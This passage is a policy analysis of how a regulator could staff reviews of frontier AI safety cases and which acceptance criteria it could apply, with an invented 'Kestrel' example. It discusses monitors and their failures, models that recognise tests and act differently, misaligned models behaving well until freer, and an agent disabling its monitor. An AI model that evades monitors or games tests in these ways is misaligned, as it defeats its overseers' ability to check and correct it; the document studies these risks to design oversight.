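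Roe also doubted that the 12-week limit made sense for large schemes. He thought rushing to meet it would force "cliff-edge" decisions, and that developers cared more about knowing when an answer would come. A single tower and a site with a thousand flats probably should have different limits. But Baroness Harding, a committee member, was right to worry about a regulator getting used to missing its targets. She recalled the regulator's previous leaders saying that, even with their best efforts, decisions would still run several weeks over the limit for months to come.

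### Why a nearly full queue is so slow

A regulator can have almost enough reviewers and still be very late. Suppose one team can complete 12 reviews a year on average, cases arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision, in years, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are numbers of cases per year. If 6 cases arrive each year, the average is 1/(12 − 6), or two months. If 9 arrive, it is four months, and if 11 arrive, it is a year. The review itself still takes only a month on average, so the applicant spends the other eleven months waiting for the team to become free.

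This happens because the team can't use quiet weeks to review cases that haven't arrived yet. When three cases arrive together, it needs spare capacity to catch up, and with 11 cases a year it has almost none. A little extra capacity would therefore help a lot. A team that could do 13 reviews a year instead of 12 would cut the average from a year to six months.

The model is a simplification. If every review took exactly a month, the average with 11 cases a year would be about six and a half months, not twelve. Delays would also be shorter with several teams sharing one queue than with one team working through its own. Reviewers may also work faster, or check less, as the backlog grows. If arrivals equal or exceed capacity, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average.

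Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It describes a regulator that has been running for a long time, but a new one often starts with a backlog. A regulator that completed 12 reviews a year and received 11 new cases would clear only one old case annually. Real applications also bunch together. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July 2026 to 64 in September, as developers tried to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October, and then fell to 6 in October. AI developers may bunch their releases too, since they often respond to each other.

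Rejections also add to the load. If half of all reviews lead to a resubmission, 6 new cases a year become 12 reviews, which would fully occupy a team that 6 reviews would keep only half busy. Regulators therefore have good reason to publish clear criteria and turn away incomplete cases at once.

### How many reviewers frontier AI would need

Khan (2026) counts roughly five US frontier developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group. Even so few companies could give reviewers a lot of work, because they release models often. Anthropic alone released two new versions of Claude Mythos between August and November 2026.

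If each of the five developers submitted three new models and three material updates a year, the regulator would receive 30 cases. METR took about ten weeks to review Anthropic's pilot report, so suppose a team can do five reviews a year. Six teams could then review exactly 30 cases, with no spare capacity to clear a backlog after a busy month. On the same assumptions about randomness as before, developers would wait about 17 weeks on average for an answer with seven teams and about 12 weeks with eight. At ten people per team, eight teams would need 80 people.

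METR's review covered only sabotage. A full safety case would also cover misuse, security and monitoring, so ten weeks may be too short to review one. The number of cases is also a guess, and it would be higher if the rule counted internal deployment as well as public release.

Eighty people is still a small number for a government, since the Building Safety Regulator had drawn on 152 of its own staff and 493 outsiders by June 2026. But Britain trains and registers building inspectors, and a fire engineer can check a staircase against established codes, whereas Khan finds that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today".

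The public bodies closest to this work have a fair amount of money or may soon get it. The head of MI6 put the AI Security Institute's funding at £80 million. If that is yearly, it would come to £1 million for each of 80 reviewers, although the Institute also has to pay for research and computing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released before the FRONTIER Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year. That money would also have to cover standards and the oversight of private auditors. But METR's team of six inside Anthropic could not do the same work at four more companies as well.

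Khan thinks computing power would be the smaller problem at $100 million a year, because testing a model costs much less than training one. The larger costs would be secure facilities for classified work and salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

### Stretching a small number of reviewers

Fees are the easiest remedy. The Building Safety Regulator charges £302 for a certificate application, plus an hourly rate for the assessment. If 80 AI reviewers cost £500,000 each per year, including support staff, the total would be £40 million a year, or £8 million for each of five developers. That is small for companies of this size. A levy on all of them would be better than a charge for each review, because the regulator would not lose income by turning a developer away or reviewing fewer models. But fees have not ended ONR's shortage of experienced inspectors.

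Fees can't create more qualified reviewers, but higher pay would attract some of those who already exist. OpenAI has proposed letting CAISI hire as the American semiconductor programme did, with faster recruitment and competitive salaries. Khan replies that this would only speed up hiring and would leave the pay gap with industry. Most suitable candidates have worked at the leading developers, so the regulator would also need to keep reviewers off their former employers' cases. In the first few years, many recruits would probably come from METR or from developers' own safety teams, and losing them might make the safety cases sent to the regulator worse.

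Governments could also license private reviewers. Before Grenfell, builders could choose a private company to check their work, a practice the Building Safety Regulator was meant to end. The regulator now uses private engineering firms, but it chooses them, sets their instructions and makes the decision itself. An AI regulator could do the same and avoid much of the conflict of interest that arises when developers hire their own reviewers. Private reviewers can also go out of business. In June 2026 the Building Safety Regulator had 73 live applications from projects whose original building control body had stopped trading, and these were hard to handle because much of the evidence it expects was unavailable.

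Khan questions whether AI needs private reviewers. They are most useful when there are too many assessments for a government to do, and five developers don't produce that many. A public team might be quicker to set up and would be able to use classified information more easily. This seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, where the regulator needs its own experts anyway to judge what a contractor tells it. Contractors could help during a surge in assessments.

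Reviewers could start work during training by studying the training method, agreeing which tests they want and examining intermediate versions of the model. This would leave less to do at the end. Roe found that one meeting could often replace four weeks of letters. But starting early shortens the wait more than it reduces the work, and reviewers would spend some time on models that are never released. They would also still need to review the final model, because the last round of training may change how it behaves. Reviewers who spend months with a developer's staff may find it harder to refuse them, so somebody else should decide whether to accept the safety case.

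When a developer builds several similar towers, the Building Safety Regulator now tries to give them to the same staff. Reviewing only what has changed would save more time. The regulator has also spent a lot of effort on small jobs. Internal refurbishments made up 54% of its gateway 2 decisions in the latest figures, and BCLP's *Building safety* (2026) reports that the government has responded to consultations on taking some minor work out of the full regime.

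An AI update that fixes spelling in one language should not need a new safety case, but it is hard to know which changes are minor. A short round of extra training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to change, and a developer could split a large change into ten small ones. The reviewer should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully reviewed, rather than with the previous version, and require a full review after a fixed period or a certain gain in capability.

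AI could also help with reviewing, and Pugsley told the Lords that the Building Safety Regulator was exploring this. For a safety case, an AI system could look for missing documents, check whether numbers agree, and read thousands of test transcripts that no team would have time to read. Suppose these tasks take up 60% of a review and AI halves the time they take. Each review would then take 70% as long, and the team in the earlier example could do about 17 a year instead of 12. With 11 cases arriving a year, the average wait would fall from a year to two months.

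That makes AI assistance potentially the most powerful remedy, but also the one that most needs checking. If the assistant is a version of the model under review, or was trained on similar data, it may miss the same problems or conceal them. Reviewers could use a different developer's model, plant errors to see whether it finds them, and read a random sample themselves. Developers will use AI too, and a company that can produce a 2,000-page safety case in an afternoon could use up all the time the reviewer has saved, so a page limit would help.

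### When the deadline passes

Some decisions will be late however many reviewers there are, so the law has to provide for delays. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, a missed deadline never results in automatic approval. If the regulator misses its deadline and the applicant has not agreed to an extension, the applicant has six weeks to ask the Secretary of State to decide instead. If the applicant does not ask and the regulator still hasn't decided, the law treats the application as rejected. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Non-determination applications for higher-risk buildings procedures* adds that the Secretary of State has no deadline. Most applicants therefore have little choice but to agree to an extension.

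OpenAI proposed the opposite default in June 2026. Under its plan for a federal law, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI lacked the staff or equipment to finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so it would weaken as CAISI's workload grew. Eight days later Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

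The choice of default also changes how people behave before the deadline. If developers may release a system when the regulator misses its deadline, they gain by submitting when the regulator is busy, sending a huge file and answering questions slowly. Legislators can also cut the regulator's budget without creating a queue. If developers must wait for a decision, their complaints about delays give the government a reason to fund the regulator properly.

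For a model that could cause a catastrophe, waiting is the better default, since a fine or a lawsuit afterwards would not undo the harm. But the state then has to pay for, or make developers pay for, enough reviewers that some are idle part of the time. As a compromise, Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead of automatic release. That would help with an unusually difficult case, but the law would still have to specify what happens when the extension runs out.

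An acceptance rule also needs an exception for urgent repairs. The owner of a tall building can repair a broken fire alarm without waiting for the regulator if the danger is urgent, but may need full approval to replace it. In July 2026 the government began consulting on whether to let owners make urgent replacements first and seek approval afterwards. An AI developer that discovers a way around its safeguards should likewise be able to block it the same day, as long as the change only restricts what the model can do and the reviewer checks it later.

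## Acceptance criteria that could be used while alignment arguments are immature

A regulator would have to tell its reviewers which safety cases to accept. For a very capable model, the natural requirement is a convincing argument that the model is aligned, but no developer can supply one yet. Until then, reviewers could use six other criteria. Each has gaps, so a reviewer would usually apply several to the same model.

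### Lack of capability, with a margin

One possible criterion is that the developer shows the model can't cause the harm, even after the improvements people are likely to make to it. The 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for better prompting, better software, and extra training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training run.

The reviewer repeats the tests and tries to get higher scores. The reviewer should also run them on a model already known to have the capability, as Kaur (2026) recommends in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the tests don't reveal the capability in that model, a low score for the new model is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them.

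Low scores on single steps can also mislead evaluators about long tasks. To test whether an agent could set up its own servers, for example, evaluators often divide the job into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what complete failure on such tests shows about a long series of attempts. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 tries. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they can make that claim for only 10 tries. An agent that saves its work and runs overnight could easily make more than that. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than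 in the test, which evaluators can't check from the test alone.

The great advantage of this criterion is that it doesn't depend on the model's aims, because a model that is incapable of causing a harm can't cause it even if it tries. But the criterion rules out more models as they improve, and the best ones can no longer be expected to fail apprentice-level hacking exercises. Ziosi and colleagues also find that companies often leave out the margin.

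### Risk no higher than that of an accepted system

On Britain's railways, a company can justify a change by comparing it with a similar system that has already proved acceptably safe. The same approach would suit routine updates to AI models, with the developer showing that the new model poses no more risk than one the reviewer has accepted for the same use. The reviewer would check that the earlier model was accepted on its own evidence and that the new one will have the same kinds of users, tools and permissions.

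However, comparisons need many tests. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. With too few tests, two models can look equally safe when one gives harmful answers twice as often. The developer should therefore have to show that any increase in risk is smaller than a stated amount, rather than report that it found no difference.

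Accepted risk can also drift upward if each model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose the tests can't detect an increase in risk of 10% or less, and each new model is 10% riskier than the one before. Every model would pass, but after 15 releases, or five years at three a year, the risk would be about four times the original. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. The remedy is to compare every model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

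The baseline against which risk is compared also matters. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a deployment by how much risk it adds relative to competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies include the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it thinks the others will. It also recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

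Developers also cite their record with earlier models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for how much confidence such a record justifies. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five well-behaved models, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that the sixth behaves badly. Even this assumes that the sixth resembles the other five, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

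### A numerical risk limit

Under a numerical limit, the developer estimates the risk and shows that it is within the limit. In American aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative and generally accepted set of AI risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. AI companies' thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross one and not the other.

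Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as a common measure for misuse. They calculate yearly harm with and without the AI system by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success, then take the difference. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $200 million. With the system, they make 12,000 attacks and 3% succeed, for a total of $360 million. The system adds $160 million in harm, which stays under a limit of $200 million. If the success rate with the system is really 4%, it adds $280 million and exceeds the limit.

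The reviewer's main job is to find the inputs that could change the answer. For AI, these inputs are often very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. A developer under pressure could choose plausible inputs that keep its model below the limit.

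Reviewers can correct some risk estimates later by comparing them with observed damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage when the real figures show no change, which would be a reason to review it. This comparison works for ordinary cybercrime, but not for a catastrophe that nobody expects to observe.

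### What a clean test record can prove

A developer could also set a limit on how often the model misbehaves and try to show by testing that the model meets it. With no failures in *n* tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, by the same arithmetic as for a disaster-free record. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure (Kaur's exact figure is 29,956). Passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, would give a bound of about 1 in 170.

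Under the 1-in-10,000 bound, a service that carries out 10 million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day, which is far too often if each failure is an attempt at sabotage.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for *t* hours without failing and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has an even chance of running for another *t* hours. Engineers would therefore have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure to have an even chance of another billion. Anyone who claims such reliability after a shorter test is relying mostly on what they believed beforehand.

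The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but AI tests often aren't, because developers write a modest number of scenarios and then vary the wording. Kaur roughly corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations on each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 tests count as about 8,800 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 1 in 2,900. If all the variations of a scenario always gave the same result, the 30,000 tests would count as only 1,200, and the bound would be 1 in 400.

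The tests also have to represent real use. Kaur compared two sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The attack prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests that would settle the question. Reliability also varies between users, a point that Littlewood and Strigini made about ordinary software and that *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies to AI.

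The model must also stay the same during testing. When a developer finds a failure, it will usually train the model not to repeat it. That is sensible, but it produces a different model, and the count of clean tests should restart from zero because a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

Testing also depends on recognising failures. If an automatic grader misses half of them, 30,000 apparently clean tests support a bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 5,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheaper computing has made very long test runs feasible, so doubts about things like grading now matter more. And if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, running more of the same tests won't help.

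Reviewers often can't check any of this from developers' reports. Kaur looked at nine reports and found only one harm measure for which a developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

### Limited credit for evidence nobody can check

Under this criterion, the reviewer caps how much a weak kind of evidence can contribute to a safety case, as ONR does for software in nuclear plants. The developer has to show that the case still holds under the cap.

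Suppose a developer claims, based on alignment tests, that its model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting serious sabotage in a year, and that its safeguards would stop 99 out of 100 attempts. Together these put the risk of successful sabotage at one in a million. The reviewer can't tell whether the model recognised that it was being tested, so it won't accept an estimate below 1 in 10 for the chance of an attempt. That raises the overall risk to 1 in 1,000. Running more of the same tests won't change the reviewer's estimate, so the developer has to improve the safeguards or reduce what the model could damage.

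The cap is hard to choose because nobody has data on alignment tests comparable to the decades of experience ONR can draw on for software. A generous cap would give false reassurance, and a very strict one would amount to a ban.

Kaur's approach suggests how a reviewer might set the cap. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and a hostile test campaign would find a problem in 90% of unsafe models and wrongly report one in 10% of safe models. A clean result would then reduce that chance to 10%. But if half of the unsafe models recognised the campaign and behaved well, it would find problems in only 45% of unsafe models, and a clean result would reduce the chance only to 38%.

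To estimate these rates, developers would have to run the campaign on models they had deliberately made unsafe. Anthropic has done something similar by training flaws into models for its auditors to find, although METR thought those flaws were too obvious. The rates would still be uncertain, because a model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

### Two independent lines of argument

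A developer can also offer two arguments, each of which would be enough by itself. The chance that both are wrong is the chance that the first is wrong multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If the second has a 50% chance of being wrong when the first is, the chance that both are wrong rises to 5%.

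A single shared assumption can account for most of the chance that both arguments are wrong. Suppose both depend on the model not recognising tests, and there is a 5% chance that it does recognise them. If the remaining doubts about each argument are independent, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared assumption.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied the effect of combining two arguments for a software safety claim, one from testing and the other from a formal check against the specification. A mistake in the specification could undermine both. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third, a useful reduction but much smaller than if the arguments had been independent. The paper also found that a second argument can reduce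 overall confidence even when its evidence is entirely favourable, though it took no position on whether this happens with real experts. Something similar could happen with AI if a perfect test record made a reviewer suspect that the model had recognised the tests.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same idea to alignment research. It compares seven techniques against seven ways they could fail, because combining techniques helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances.

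The reviewer should list the assumptions behind each argument, suppose one of them is false, and see whether both arguments fail. The most promising pair of arguments for AI is probably an alignment argument and a containment argument, since a locked-down computer limits what a model can do whatever its aims. The two arguments would still share a weakness if the model had helped write the containment software.

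Shared staff can be another weakness. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives the example of one team and one budget covering incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and shutting the system down. An emergency that overwhelmed the team could affect all three.

### No unresolved defeater after hostile review

The developer must answer every serious objection that a hostile team can find. The reviewer appoints the team, gives it access to the model and the staff, and decides whether each answer is good enough. Minor objections should go on the record without delaying acceptance, so the reviewer must define "serious" before the work starts. METR's category of "critical" issues, which would lead it to reject a report's main conclusion, is a reasonable model.

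The weakness of relying on a team to find flaws is that a poor team finds nothing. Using two teams that don't communicate gives some idea of how many flaws they have missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 serious flaws and the second finds 10, including 8 of the first team's. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's flaws, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they have found 14, so they would have missed one. If they had only 2 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 60 and they would have missed 40.

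This estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The method also misses any kind of flaw that neither team thought to look for.

Reviewers should be careful not to penalise developers for being candid about their assumptions. Under the simplest ways of scoring a safety case, each uncertain claim added lowers the total confidence, so a developer could improve its score by leaving assumptions unstated. An assumption that the hostile team has to uncover should count against the developer more than one the developer disclosed.

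### Accepting part of what the developer asks for

A safety case that is too weak for general release may be strong enough for a more limited deployment. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes the confidence a decision requires from the confidence an argument provides. With partial acceptance, the reviewer can reduce the confidence required by limiting who uses the model, what they use it for, how long they can use it, and how much it can do without a person's approval.

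During a trial, the developer monitors the model and reports what it finds. Permission should end on a set date unless the reviewer renews it, because an overworked reviewer might otherwise let the trial continue by default. The reviewer should also say in advance what would end the trial early, such as a confirmed attempt by the model to disable its monitor. If everyone agrees to these conditions beforehand, it is harder to dispute later whether an incident matters.

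A trial with real users provides better evidence than invented tests, but a clean trial doesn't by itself justify a large expansion. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a model completes a trial without a serious failure and there is no other evidence, it has a 50% chance of getting through another trial of the same size and about a 9% chance of getting through one ten times as large. Expansion is therefore reasonable only if people could contain and repair a failure at the next stage. A misaligned model might also behave well until it had more freedom, so the limits on what it can do matter more than its record.

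Partial acceptance doesn't suit a model whose weights the developer publishes, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards, train it further and run it for as long as they like. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for access through the developer's public service and can exceed 1 for published weights.

For an open-weight model, the reviewer has to assume that users will remove every safeguard, and the capability margin has to cover years of improvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sensibly recommends lighter checks for open models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for any that exceed the best closed models. But it acknowledges that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm could follow. A developer could first offer the model through its own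 servers, so that the reviewer can see how people use it before deciding whether to allow the release of the weights, which nobody can reverse.

Models used only inside the developer have few users, but they may have more freedom than any customer would give them, including access to the code that trains and monitors their successors. Ziosi and colleagues note that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first and that outsiders know little about how companies decide to allow it. The reviewer should limit what these models can change. It might let a model write code freely but require a person to approve any change to training or monitoring software. The reviewer would have to accept the safety case before the developer gave the model those permissions.

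### An invented submission

Suppose a developer wants to release Kestrel, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Any business could use it through the developer's servers and leave it running unattended on live systems for a day at a time. The developer also wants to publish the weights after six months. The reviewer has set the danger level at a score of 30% on both the biology and cyberattack tests, and requires Kestrel to score at least 10 percentage points below that on each.

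| Criterion | Kestrel's evidence | Reviewer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability | Scores 8% on biology and 45% on cyberattacks | Passes on biology (18% with the margin); fails on cyberattacks |
| No riskier than an accepted system | Any increase over the previous model is within the permitted amount in supervised sessions of an hour | Passes for those sessions only, since the previous model never worked unattended |
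| Unauthorised actions in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 clean tests, made from 1,200 scenarios with 25 variations each | Fails, because the correlation between variations is 0.1 and the bound is about 1 in 2,900 |
| Limited credit | Good results in alignment tests that the model often suspected were tests | The case for unattended work fails under the cap |
| Two independent arguments | Alignment tests, and a monitor built from Kestrel itself | Fails, because one flaw in Kestrel could defeat both |
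| No unresolved defeater | Fixes for 13 of the 14 serious flaws that two hostile teams found | One remains: the monitor misses harm spread over several sessions |

The reviewer refuses general release and unattended work. It also refuses publication of the weights, because Kestrel is above the danger level for cyberattacks and anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards.

The developer then asks for a trial with 200 businesses, none of which runs critical infrastructure. It replaces the monitor with one built from a different company's model. Sessions last an hour, and a person has to approve every change to a live system. The developer wipes Kestrel's memory and working files after each session so that Kestrel can't easily continue a plan in the next one. The developer also blocks requests for help with cyberattacks.

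If each business gives Kestrel 10 tasks a day for 180 days, Kestrel will do 360,000 tasks. At 1 unauthorised action in 2,900 tasks, it could attempt about 120. If the people approving its work catch nine out of ten, about 12 would take effect, each on one company's systems. The reviewer decides this is tolerable and accepts the case for six months. It can do this without believing that Kestrel is aligned, as long as it believes that a misaligned Kestrel couldn't do much worse within the limits. It therefore asks the hostile teams to attack the limits themselves before the trial starts.

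If the trial ends without any unauthorised attempts, the bound for tasks like these falls to about 1 in 120,000, provided the monitor would have detected any. The developer could then reasonably ask to add more supervised customers, but it would need a new argument for unattended work, because the trial included none. If the hostile teams had seen Kestrel try to disable its monitor, the reviewer should have refused the trial too until the developer could explain why.

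### When no alignment argument is good enough

Some developers will want to give a model so much freedom that no set of limits would keep a failure small. Only a good alignment argument could then support acceptance. Without one, the reviewer can refuse, accept provisionally, or require a fixed list of precautions instead.

The best case for refusing approval is that the developer hasn't shown what the rule requires. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody could demonstrate the reliability some critical software needed, and they still thought so in 2011. They did not regard the difficulty of proof as a reason to accept weaker proof. Provisional acceptance also tends to become permanent, because customers come to depend on the product. Refusal gives developers a strong reason to pay for the missing research. But the developer may keep using the model internally, and a rival in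 another country may release something worse.

Supporters of provisional acceptance can reply that some evidence only comes from use. Engineers have rarely had full proof before putting a new technology into service, and a reviewer that waits for it could wait for decades while people go without the model's benefits. Littlewood and Strigini mention setting less stringent requirements for some systems early in their service. They add that this should be an openly political decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

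A reviewer can confirm that a developer has taken fixed precautions, such as isolating its model, recording what the model does, using an independent monitor and protecting the weights from theft. Every developer would face the same requirements, and the reviewer wouldn't have to pretend to know the probability of a disaster. Airliner software was certified in roughly this way, and modern airliners have a very good safety record. Clymer and colleagues have suggested turning safety case arguments into hard standards for AI.

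Littlewood and Strigini were unimpressed by this approach even in aviation. In their summary, DO-178B, the aircraft software standard, required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could prove it, allowed software to be certified by some other, insufficient method. They found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improved the chances of success. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case should respond to the particular system. This objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because AI developers have less experience to show which precautions work.

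Refusal seems right when a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerously capable model or lets it work unsupervised on critical systems. Provisional acceptance is reasonable when limits on deployment would keep the damage tolerable even if the model were misaligned. Every acceptance should require fixed precautions as minimum conditions, but taking them all doesn't show that a model is safe.

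A government may still want a model deployed before anyone can show that it meets the limit, perhaps because a rival power already has one. Ministers should then change the limit publicly and take responsibility for the extra risk, rather than press the reviewer to find the safety case convincing.
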